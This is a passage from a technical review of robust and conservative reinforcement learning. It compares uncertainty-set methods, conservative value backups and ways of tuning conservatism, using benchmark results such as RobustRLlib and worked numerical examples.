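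Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, prove bounds on how many samples this protection needs, assuming a simulator that can be queried at any state and action. The number depends on the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal environment, because an adversary with a KL set can make a rare outcome much more common. If that probability is 0.001, the discount factor is 0.99 and the radius is 0.1, their bounds imply that the robust problem needs between about 11 and 350 times as many samples as an ordinary one, ignoring constants and logarithms.

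When the radius is very small, the robust problem needs about as many samples as an ordinary one. When the radius is at least log(1/p), which is 2.3 in the running example, the adversary can make any possible outcome certain, so only the worst outcome matters, as in Heger's minimax criterion. The number of samples needed for each state-action pair is then proportional to 1/p, enough to see every rare outcome at least once.

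These theorems give a number of samples sufficient to get close to the best worst-case return over a set chosen in advance. A conservative method without a set cannot have such a guarantee, because its worst case is undefined. CQL's guarantee, for example, covers only the environment that produced the data. An expectile implies a set, so a similar theorem is possible in principle, but the proof that ExpectRL's backups converge does not give the number of samples needed.

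### What each family asks of the designer

Some robust MDP algorithms need special simulators and adversaries, but RFQI does not. The table compares the algorithms' main requirements.

| Method | Designer chooses | Data or simulator | Extra computing | Main guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectile backup | Expectile level | Nominal simulator | Almost none | Lower bound over the implied set, for exact backups |
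| CQL | Penalty weight | Fixed dataset | One extra loss term | Lower bound on the policy's value in the data's environment |
| Minimum of critics | Number of critics | Fixed dataset | Several critics | Protection depends on how the critics disagree |
| RFQI | Radius | Fixed dataset with broad coverage | A second network | Nearly the best worst case over the set |
| Robust Q-learning | Radius | One nominal trajectory | Little | Same, with a much tighter sample bound, for small problems |
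| Adversarial training | Kind and strength of disturbance | Simulator that accepts disturbances | A second agent | Usually none with neural networks |
| Domain randomisation | Parameters and their ranges | Adjustable simulator | Many simulator settings | None outside the ranges |

RFQI and the expectile backup require almost the same input, a single number that sets how much weight to give bad outcomes. Unlike the expectile parameter, RFQI's number has a direct meaning as a share of probability, which makes it easier to discuss but not necessarily easier to choose.

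Adversarial training and domain randomisation require more control over the simulator. For instance, M2TD3 had a worst-case score close to that of the randomised version of ExpectRL, and both needed a simulator with adjustable masses and frictions.

### A benchmark with 273 changed conditions

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, 2025) reported significant deficiencies in both standard and robust algorithms. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) then made a much broader comparison. Its library, dated October 2026, contains 23 algorithms, and the tests cover 273 altered conditions.

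The main experiment uses 20 of the algorithms and 220 of the conditions, with the conditions split evenly between online and offline agents. The tasks include walking, moving objects, navigating a maze and driving. On the three walking robots, the researchers changed gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, which gives four levels of shift. The levels are less orderly on other tasks. In one reaching task, motor strength is a tenth of normal at the third level and double at the fourth.

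Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times, then stopped the learning and tested each agent for 20 episodes per condition. They rescaled the returns so that 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 is the score of an expert or another good reference.

On average, the robust methods outscored the standard methods at every level of shift. Both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew, and the robust methods' lead shrank from 10.3 points at the mildest level to 5.1, its smallest, at the most severe.

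Part of the lead at the mildest level may come from training on similar conditions. Domain randomisation, one of the 14 robust methods, varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10 per cent on the walking robots. The mildest tests are at the edge of that range and the others are outside it.

### Conservative methods on both sides

The benchmark's standard and robust categories do not correspond to conservative-value and robust-MDP methods. Its standard offline methods were designed to cope with missing data, and most of them are conservative. Two of its robust offline methods, RORL and RAMBO, do not use an explicit uncertainty set. RAMBO trains an environment model to lower the policy's values while staying close to the data.

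| Offline method | Label in the benchmark | How it is conservative |
|---|---|---|
| RFQI | Robust | Worst case over a total-variation set |
| RORL | Robust | Minimum of ten critics, with a value penalty near the data |
| RAMBO | Robust | Learned model trained against the policy |
| IQL | Standard | Learns only from recorded actions |
| TD3+BC | Standard | Penalty for departing from recorded actions |
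| MOPO | Standard | Reward penalty where learned models are uncertain |

The library's version of RFQI uses a worst-case target and also keeps its actions close to the recorded ones, as BCQ does, which gives it some protection against missing data.

Chen and colleagues measured the gains of each family of robust methods by comparing each method with its base learner, the algorithm it was built on, and by comparing the family with the average of all six standard methods. The table gives both gains in points, with 95 per cent intervals for the gains over base learners.

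| Family | Gain over own base learner | Gain over standard average |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 9.5 |
| Online, disturbed simulator | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule (RFQI, RORL, ATLA-IQL) | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 2.9 |
| Offline, altered data (RAMBO, RSC-IQL) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 7.6 |
| Offline, generated futures (ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL) | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 9.8 |

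The first column, which is the fairer test, shows smaller gains offline than online, and two of the three offline intervals include zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets may not cover the altered conditions well, and that conservative updates may limit what a robust method can add. The tests with faulty motors also pointed to missing experience as a major cause. The benchmark did not vary the amount of conservatism, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

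The second column mixes the effect of the robust mechanism with the quality of the base learner. The methods that generate futures all build on IQL and beat it by only 2.5 points but beat the standard average by 9.8, so IQL itself must be about 7.3 points above that average. The average also includes PPO and SAC, which learned online and faced partly different tasks.

RFQI, RORL and RAMBO have no matched base learner in the benchmark, so they do not contribute to the first column. The 3.8 comes only from ATLA-IQL, which adds an adversary that falsifies the agent's observations, and the −0.1 comes only from RSC-IQL, which rewrites records to break misleading correlations.

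The offline methods can still be compared roughly by assuming that each method counts equally within its family. ATLA-IQL would be about 11 points above the standard average and RAMBO about 8 above, close to IQL. RFQI and RORL together would average about 1 point below the standard average, or 8.5 below IQL. The five standard methods other than IQL, which include TD3+BC and MOPO, would average almost 9 points below IQL.

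Chen and colleagues call RORL their strongest offline robust algorithm. If it was also the strongest in the main experiment, RFQI must have scored at least 20 points below IQL.

A low score for RFQI would not be strong evidence against robust MDPs. The benchmark set RFQI's radius, ε, to 0.5 on Hopper and the door-opening task, and to 0.3 elsewhere. If each action always leads to the same next state, the best cap is that state's value, and RFQI's target becomes r + γ(1−ε)V(s′), which is an ordinary backup with a smaller discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a radius of 0.5, the discount factor falls to 0.495, so the agent looks only about two steps ahead. This is probably a problem on Hopper, because its simulator is almost entirely predictable. RFQI's networks would not fit the formula exactly, and staying close to recorded actions may partly make up for the short horizon.

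Other settings also make the scores hard to interpret. RORL trained for three million updates on some tasks and RAMBO for two million, while IQL, TD3+BC and MOPO trained for one million. RFQI trained for 500,000 larger updates and kept its best version, whereas the others kept their last. On HalfCheetah, RORL's extra value penalty had zero weight. On Walker, RAMBO's adversary had zero weight, so RAMBO's score there is little evidence about adversarial models.

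None of the experiments described here replaced a conservative backup with a robust MDP backup while keeping everything else the same. Comparing RFQI with ordinary fitted Q-iteration isolates the effect of a worst-case target, and comparing ExpectRL at different expectile levels isolates the effect of the expectile. The methods built on IQL add a robust mechanism to a learner that is already conservative, and so far the mechanism has added little.

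### Which shift a method is built for

Each robust method is designed for a particular kind of shift, but its purpose does not reliably predict where it performs best. Chen and colleagues tested agents on Hopper with altered observations, actions, dynamics and delays. Among the online methods, domain randomisation performed best on changed dynamics, as intended, but also on delayed actions. ATLA-SA, which trains against falsified observations, performed best on altered observations and also on altered actions. Among the offline methods, the best performer varied with the kind of shift.

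ATLA-SA's success may have other causes. Its policy has a memory of the last 100 steps, which can help it detect a persistent fault. It also trained for about five million steps, compared with two million for its base learner, PPO.

A separate test on a simulated humanoid and a robot arm comes closer to isolating the mechanisms, because all five methods use PPO and have the same number of training interactions within each task. One of them, SPiDR, trains in randomised simulators and is conservative about safety costs instead of rewards, adding a penalty to its cost estimate where the simulators disagree about the next state.

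SPiDR and ordinary domain randomisation both opened a drawer 99.6 per cent of the time under changed conditions. SPiDR stayed within the limit on strain at the arm's joints in 84 per cent of episodes, and domain randomisation in none. But SPiDR, unlike domain randomisation, was also trained to respect that limit, so its penalty is only part of the explanation.

### Two margins for two threats

The strongest case for combining the families comes from theory. Jose Blanchet, Miao Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism Is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use one margin for missing data and another for a changed environment. The algorithm first collects the nominal models that are plausible given the data. It then draws an uncertainty set around each of them and looks for the policy with the best worst case over all these sets:

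max over π of min over plausible P of min over P′ in U(P) of the return of π in P′

The collection of plausible models shrinks as data accumulate, but the radius of U stays the same.

Suppose that the data for the running example contain 100 tries of the risky action, with ten bad outcomes. Two standard errors give a margin of 0.06 for sampling error. The designer also wants to guard against a rise of 0.05 in the chance of the bad outcome. The three possible estimates of the risky action's value are

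- sampling margin only: 10 − 30 × 0.16 = 5.2
- change margin only: 10 − 30 × 0.15 = 5.5
- both margins: 10 − 30 × 0.21 = 3.7

Only the agent with both margins takes the safe action. This would be the right choice if the true chance of a bad outcome were 0.14 and later rose to 0.19, because the risky action would then be worth 4.3. After a million tries with the same share of bad outcomes, the sampling margin is negligible and the risky action's value with both margins is 5.48, so the agent takes the risky action. This is also right, as long as the chance of a bad outcome rises by no more than 0.05.

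The sampling margin also loosens the proof's requirements on the data. RFQI's guarantee needs data covering everything that any policy might do. With both margins, the data need to cover only what the best robust policy would do, because the algorithm assigns low values to policies that the data do not cover. But the data must cover that policy's behavior in every environment in the uncertainty set. Data from an expert that never stumbles may not be enough, since the robust policy would have to recover from stumbles in some of those environments.

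Blanchet and colleagues prove that the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Their general algorithm is hard to run because it must search over policies, plausible models and altered models together. Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi developed a simpler version for small problems, which calculates a robust KL backup and subtracts a penalty where data are scarce. RFQI follows a similar idea by combining a worst-case target with actions close to the data, but it lacks this guarantee.

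### From simulators to physical robots

Real robots usually face several changes at once. Chen and colleagues simulated this on Hopper by combining changes in friction, mass and motor strength with pushes, noisy torques and delayed actions. They took this mixture from a project that trained real humanoid robots. RORL and ATLA-SA, which they regard as their strongest offline and online robust methods, both fell below half of their normal scores. Both did so again in a second test, where a robot arm had to push an object.

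Changed dynamics did the most damage in both tests. Delays were second on Hopper, where they lowered the score by about two-thirds because a late correction makes the robot fall. For the arm, moving the goal was second and lowered the score by a quarter.

Chen and colleagues also used measurements from a physical robot to check whether their simulated changes were realistic. The robot's commands arrived 83 milliseconds late and had errors of about 0.02 radians. Both figures match the second of four severity levels in a test of a model that turns camera images into robot movements. At the most severe levels, that model kept 95 per cent of its performance when gravity changed but only 33 per cent when the images were blurred.

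The tests ran in simulation and used the robot only for measurements. None of the comparisons described here tested conservative agents against robust MDP agents on physical hardware, so they don't show which kind performs better there.

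## Studies of how much conservatism to use

A designer using a conservative method must decide how conservative to make it. Clavier and colleagues argue that an expectile level is easier to interpret and choose than the penalty weight in methods that trade the mean off against the standard deviation. They do not claim that it is easier to interpret or choose than the radius of an uncertainty set, and they admit that the set an expectile implies is not very interpretable.

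The expectile level lies between 0 and 0.5 and has no units, so a designer can cover most of the range by trying four or five values. But this only helps if the designer has a score for comparing them, and most studies use the return in the unchanged environment.

### From too little to too much

To see what a full sweep would look like, suppose the safe action in the running example now yields 6 with probability 0.95 and −14 with probability 0.05, so its mean is still 5. The agent can also do nothing, which is worth 0. The table shows what an expectile agent would do, and what it would earn before and after the risky action's chance of a bad outcome rises to 0.25.

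| Expectile level | Choice | Mean return before the change | Mean return after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.50 | Risky action | 7 | 2.5 |
| 0.11 to 0.30 | Safe action | 5 | 5 |
| Below 0.11 | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

In the middle range, the agent gives up some return before the change and gains more after it. Below 0.11 it does worse than the safe action in both environments.

Published sweeps rarely cover the whole range. Clavier and colleagues tested levels of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, where 0.5 is the ordinary average and lower levels are more conservative. In the unchanged simulator, 0.2 or 0.3 worked best on Ant, Hopper and Walker, 0.4 worked best on HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup, and 0.5 was never the best. They tested nothing below 0.2, so the results do not show at what level the agents would become too conservative.

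Two of the experiments described earlier reached that point. SCPO could produce poor policies when its neighbourhood was only twice the usual size, and risk-averse agents learned never to move in an early version of the delivery task. Every move in that task brings a guaranteed penalty and an uncertain benefit, so an agent that gives enough weight to bad outcomes prefers to stand still.

The best setting also differs between tasks. In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues trained two versions of the same agent, one with conservative values and one without. The conservative version did better on Hopper and worse on HalfCheetah.

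### The cost to exploration

An agent that learns by interaction chooses its own data, so conservatism can stop it from discovering good actions. Suppose a familiar action is worth 6 and an unfamiliar one is worth 8, and the critics' estimates of the unfamiliar action average 8 but typically differ by 4. If the agent subtracts more than half of that difference, it values the unfamiliar action below 6 and avoids it. The critics then get no new data about the action, so their estimates still differ and the penalty remains.

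Kamil Ciosek and colleagues called this problem pessimistic underexploration in 2019. Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic, explores with a high estimate of each action's value but trains its critics with a low one. In tests by Moskovitz and colleagues, it scored higher than soft actor-critic on Ant (4,761 vs. 3,421) but slightly lower on Walker (4,786 vs. 4,984).

Offline agents cannot explore, so they do not face this trade-off. A level of conservatism that works well on a fixed dataset may therefore be too high for an agent that still has to collect its data.

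### Trying several settings during training

Instead of training a separate agent at each setting, a designer can let one agent try several settings as it learns. Moskovitz and colleagues do this with a bandit algorithm, a method for repeatedly choosing among options with unknown payoffs. Each setting has a score u, and the algorithm picks a setting at the start of each episode with probability p proportional to exp(u). After the episode, it updates the score of that setting:

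u ← u + η (R − R_previous) / p

R is the return of the episode, R_previous is the return of the one before, and η is a step size. Dividing by p compensates for the algorithm trying unlikely settings less often. With four equally likely settings and η = 0.2, an improvement of 1 raises the chosen setting's probability from 25 to 43 per cent. An improvement of 100 would raise it to almost 100 per cent, so the rule is sensitive to the scale of the returns.

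Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP) trains two critics and has two settings. The optimistic setting uses the average of the critics' values, which tends to be too high because of the maximisation bias. The conservative setting subtracts about 0.71 times the difference between the critics' values from that average. If the critics estimate 8 and 6, the two settings give 7 and 5.59. TD3 would use the minimum, 6, so TOP's conservative setting is slightly more conservative than TD3.

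TOP's critics also learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. Moskovitz and colleagues tested the bandit and the distributional critics separately. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

| Robot | TD3 | Distributional critics only | Bandit only | Both (TOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 5,386 | 5,003 | 5,445 | 5,899 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,566 | 11,170 | 12,477 | 13,144 |
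| Hopper | 3,390 | 3,392 | 3,458 | 3,688 |
| Walker | 4,412 | 4,560 | 4,832 | 5,111 |
| Ant | 4,242 | 5,642 | 6,096 | 6,336 |

The bandit alone improved on TD3 on all five robots, though only slightly on Humanoid and Hopper. TOP matched the fixed optimistic setting on HalfCheetah and the fixed conservative one on Hopper, so on those two robots its advantage was finding the better setting without a separate sweep. On Ant, the bandit became more conservative for the first half of training and less conservative after that.

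AutoExpectRL, by Clavier and colleagues, uses the same bandit to choose among the four expectile levels. Its critic and policy networks each have a shared body with four outputs, one per level. All four outputs train on all the data, and the bandit decides which policy acts in each episode. In the unchanged simulator, AutoExpectRL came within about 6 per cent of the best fixed level on all five robots and beat TD3 on every robot except HalfCheetah.

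It also did well on altered robots, with a better worst case than TD3 on 13 of the 15 tasks. The printed worst-case scores for the other two are probably misprints, because each is higher than the average for the same task, which is impossible. It usually came close to the best fixed level, but on Walker with varied friction it scored 1,990, compared with 2,770 for the best fixed level. Clavier and colleagues say that for testing they choose the best of the four options "to maximize the reward", which leaves open whether they used results from the altered robots to make that choice.

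AutoExpectRL does not work with domain randomisation. If an easier floor adds 2,000 to the return and a better expectile level adds 100, a comparison between consecutive episodes mostly reflects the floor.

### Adjusting the penalty to cancel bias

Returns are a slow and noisy guide, since each episode gives the bandit only one number. Cetin and Celiktutan (2023), in *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement Learning*, use the critics' own errors instead, which are available at every update. Their method, Generalized Pessimism Learning or GPL, trains several critics towards the target

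r + γ [ average of the critics − w × average difference between pairs of critics ]

where the differences ignore sign. With two critics and w = 0.5, this is the minimum that TD3 uses.

GPL raises w when the values appear too high and lowers it when they appear too low. It assumes that the critics are accurate on average for the recorded actions, because the policy did not choose those actions to maximise the critics' current estimates. The target depends on the action the current policy would take next, which the policy may have chosen because the critics overvalue it. If the critics value the recorded actions at 7 on average and the targets average 7.5, GPL treats the extra 0.5 as overestimation and raises w. If the targets average 6.6, it lowers w.

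Cetin and Celiktutan acknowledge that the assumption may fail with neural networks, because errors in the targets also gradually enter the critics' estimates for recorded actions. In their tests, though, GPL kept the measured bias much closer to zero than fixed penalties did.

When GPL was started with w at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on three robots, the weight moved towards a different range on each. The final weights of the three best runs averaged 0.86 for Humanoid, 0.53 for Ant and 0.34 for Walker. If two critics estimate 8 and 6, these weights lower their average of 7 to 5.28, 5.94 and 6.32. A designer who found the best weight for Humanoid and reused it on Walker would therefore subtract about two and a half times as much as Walker's own weight would.

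Fixing w at these task-specific values worked considerably better than using one fixed value for all three robots. On Humanoid and Walker, it came close to the final performance of the adaptive version, which still did best overall. The three values are only approximate, because w changed slowly and rarely settled before training ended.

Cetin and Celiktutan conclude that harder tasks need more conservatism, but three robots are little evidence for this. The expectile results suggest the opposite, since Clavier and colleagues needed a low, very conservative level on Walker but only a mildly conservative one on HumanoidStandup, the harder task. The best setting probably depends on the algorithm as well as the task, so a designer cannot simply copy it from another study.

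GPL also did much better on Ant and Walker than a TOP-style bandit that chose between two values of w, though the bandit matched it on Humanoid. The comparison may be unfair to TOP because Cetin and Celiktutan gave the bandit a conservative weight of √2 (about 1.41). They intended this to match TOP's penalty, but TOP's formula corresponds to a weight of 0.71.

The clearest evidence that conservatism harms exploration comes from tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. In one, the agent must swing up a pole and rarely receives a reward until it succeeds. DrQv2, an algorithm that uses the smaller of two critics' values, scored 503 out of 1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 411 over five runs. A spread that wide suggests some runs hardly ever found the reward. When GPL's penalty replaced the minimum, the average rose to 837 and the standard deviation fell to 15.

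Making the policy more optimistic early in training helped a little more. Cetin and Celiktutan reduced the policy's penalty weight by 0.5 at first and phased out the reduction over 500,000 steps. Over twelve image-based tasks, the average score was 671 for DrQv2, 720 for GPL and 744 for GPL with this addition. In a test on three of the tasks, doubling the initial reduction slowed learning but barely changed the final average.

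### A separate correction for each action

GPL uses the same weight in every state, although some estimates need more correction than others. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) points out that overestimation does harm only when it is greater for some actions than for others.

ADDQ keeps two sets of estimates, as double Q-learning does, and each set records a distribution of returns. When it updates set A, it finds the next action that A values most and mixes the two sets' values for that action:

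r + γ [ m × A's value + (1 − m) × B's value ]

ADDQ mixes two value estimates, A and B, giving A weight m and B weight 1 − m. Setting m = 1 gives ordinary Q-learning, which tends to overestimate, and m = 0 gives double Q-learning, which can underestimate. ADDQ chooses m by comparing the variance of the updated action's returns with the average variance for all actions in that state. It sets m to 0.75 if the ratio is below 0.75, to 0.25 if the ratio is above 1.25, and to 0.5 otherwise. If A's value is 8 and B's is 6, the mixture is 7.5, 6.5 or 7 respectively.

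On ten Atari games, ADDQ performed better overall than both ordinary and double Q-learning, and it did not fail completely on any game. On MuJoCo robots it again outperformed both but did much worse than the smaller-of-two-critics rule, as Döring and colleagues expected. They chose the thresholds by hand and suggest learning them in future work.

Döring and colleagues prove that, for problems small enough for a table, ADDQ's values converge to those of ordinary Q-learning. Its rule may still look like risk aversion, because it corrects actions with variable outcomes more strongly. In the original running example, the risky action has a variance of 81 and the safe action a variance of 0, so the ratio for the risky action is 2 and it gets the strongest correction. With enough data, however, both sets of estimates value the risky action at 7, and so does any mixture of them.

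### What the tuners optimise

TOP and AutoExpectRL adjust conservatism to get high returns in the training environment, while GPL and ADDQ adjust it to make the values accurate there. Neither aim provides information about how the environment might later change.

In the original running example, an agent takes the risky action at expectile levels of 0.4 and 0.5 and earns 7 on average. At 0.2 and 0.3 it takes the safe action and earns 5. A bandit that works as intended will therefore learn to prefer 0.4 or 0.5, which leave the agent with 2.5 after the change. GPL would aim for an unbiased value of 7 and make the same choice. A more accurate tuner makes this outcome more likely because it is less likely to choose a cautious setting by mistake.

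AutoExpectRL nevertheless improved the worst case on altered robots. On Ant, Hopper and Walker, the levels that gave the best return in the unchanged simulator were also quite low, so a search for that return happened to find conservative settings. This may be common when a critic's errors are large, because the same correction then helps with both those errors and changes to the robot. It will not happen when the critic is already accurate and protecting against changes lowers the return in the unchanged simulator.

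None of the experiments with TOP, GPL or ADDQ changed the environment after training. Their results support adjusting conservatism to improve learning, but they are not evidence that the chosen level of conservatism is suitable when the environment changes.

### Compared with choosing a radius

One advantage of a radius is that a designer can sometimes derive it from measurements. Suppose the chance of the bad outcome is 0.1 in the simulator and 0.08 to 0.17 in measurements at several sites. A total-variation radius of 0.07 covers all of them. The risky action's worst-case value is then 10 − 30 × 0.17 = 4.9, so the agent takes the safe action.

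The same measurements can determine an expectile level. Raising the chance from 0.1 to 0.17 multiplies the odds by about 1.84, which corresponds to a level of about 0.35 and gives the same value of 4.9. So when a conservative rule implies a known uncertainty set, choosing its setting is the same problem as choosing a radius. Converting a radius to an expectile level is less reliable with a neural network, because an expectile critic is also affected by its own errors. GPL's weight can't be converted this way, because disagreement between critics depends on the training data, not on how much the sites differ.

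Measurements do not always give a useful radius for the uncertainty set. In a deterministic simulator, if a small change in friction moves the next state by a millimetre, all the probability moves to a different state, and the total-variation distance is 1, the largest possible. A set that large lets the adversary send the agent anywhere. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it accounts for how far the state moves.

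Researchers often choose the radius by judgement. Chen and colleagues, for example, used only two radii for RFQI, even though the altered conditions varied by task. A conservative setting usually takes less computation to test than a radius because it needs no worst-case calculation, but the designer must still decide how large a change to prepare for.

### Validation in altered simulators

One way to choose how much conservatism to use is to train agents at several settings in the nominal simulator, test them all in altered simulators and keep the one with the best worst-case score. The number of test episodes depends on how many parameters vary. With ten values per parameter and 30 episodes per combination, as in the benchmark that Clavier and colleagues used, comparing four expectile levels takes 1,200 episodes for one parameter and 120,000 for three. Such testing is feasible in simulation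 but rarely on physical robots.

The chosen agent needs to be tested again in simulators that were not used to choose it. If four settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score will be about one standard deviation too high on average. The designer's choice of setting therefore introduces the same maximisation bias as the agent's choice of action.

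The designer specifies an uncertainty set by choosing which frictions and masses to test. Picking the conservatism setting with the best worst-case performance then solves a small robust problem over a handful of trained policies. This requires less than robust training, because the agent never has to learn in the altered simulators and the designer does not need a formula for the worst case. The tests don't guarantee performance in conditions between or beyond those tested.

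Designers can validate an agent without specifying how environments differ if they test it in a random sample of real ones. Suppose a company picks 20 of its warehouses at random and tests a finished agent in each. If the next warehouse comes from the same population, the chance that the agent does worse there than in any of the 20 is at most 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. This figure applies only if the company did not use those 20 warehouses to choose the agent's setting, and only while new warehouses resemble the old ones.
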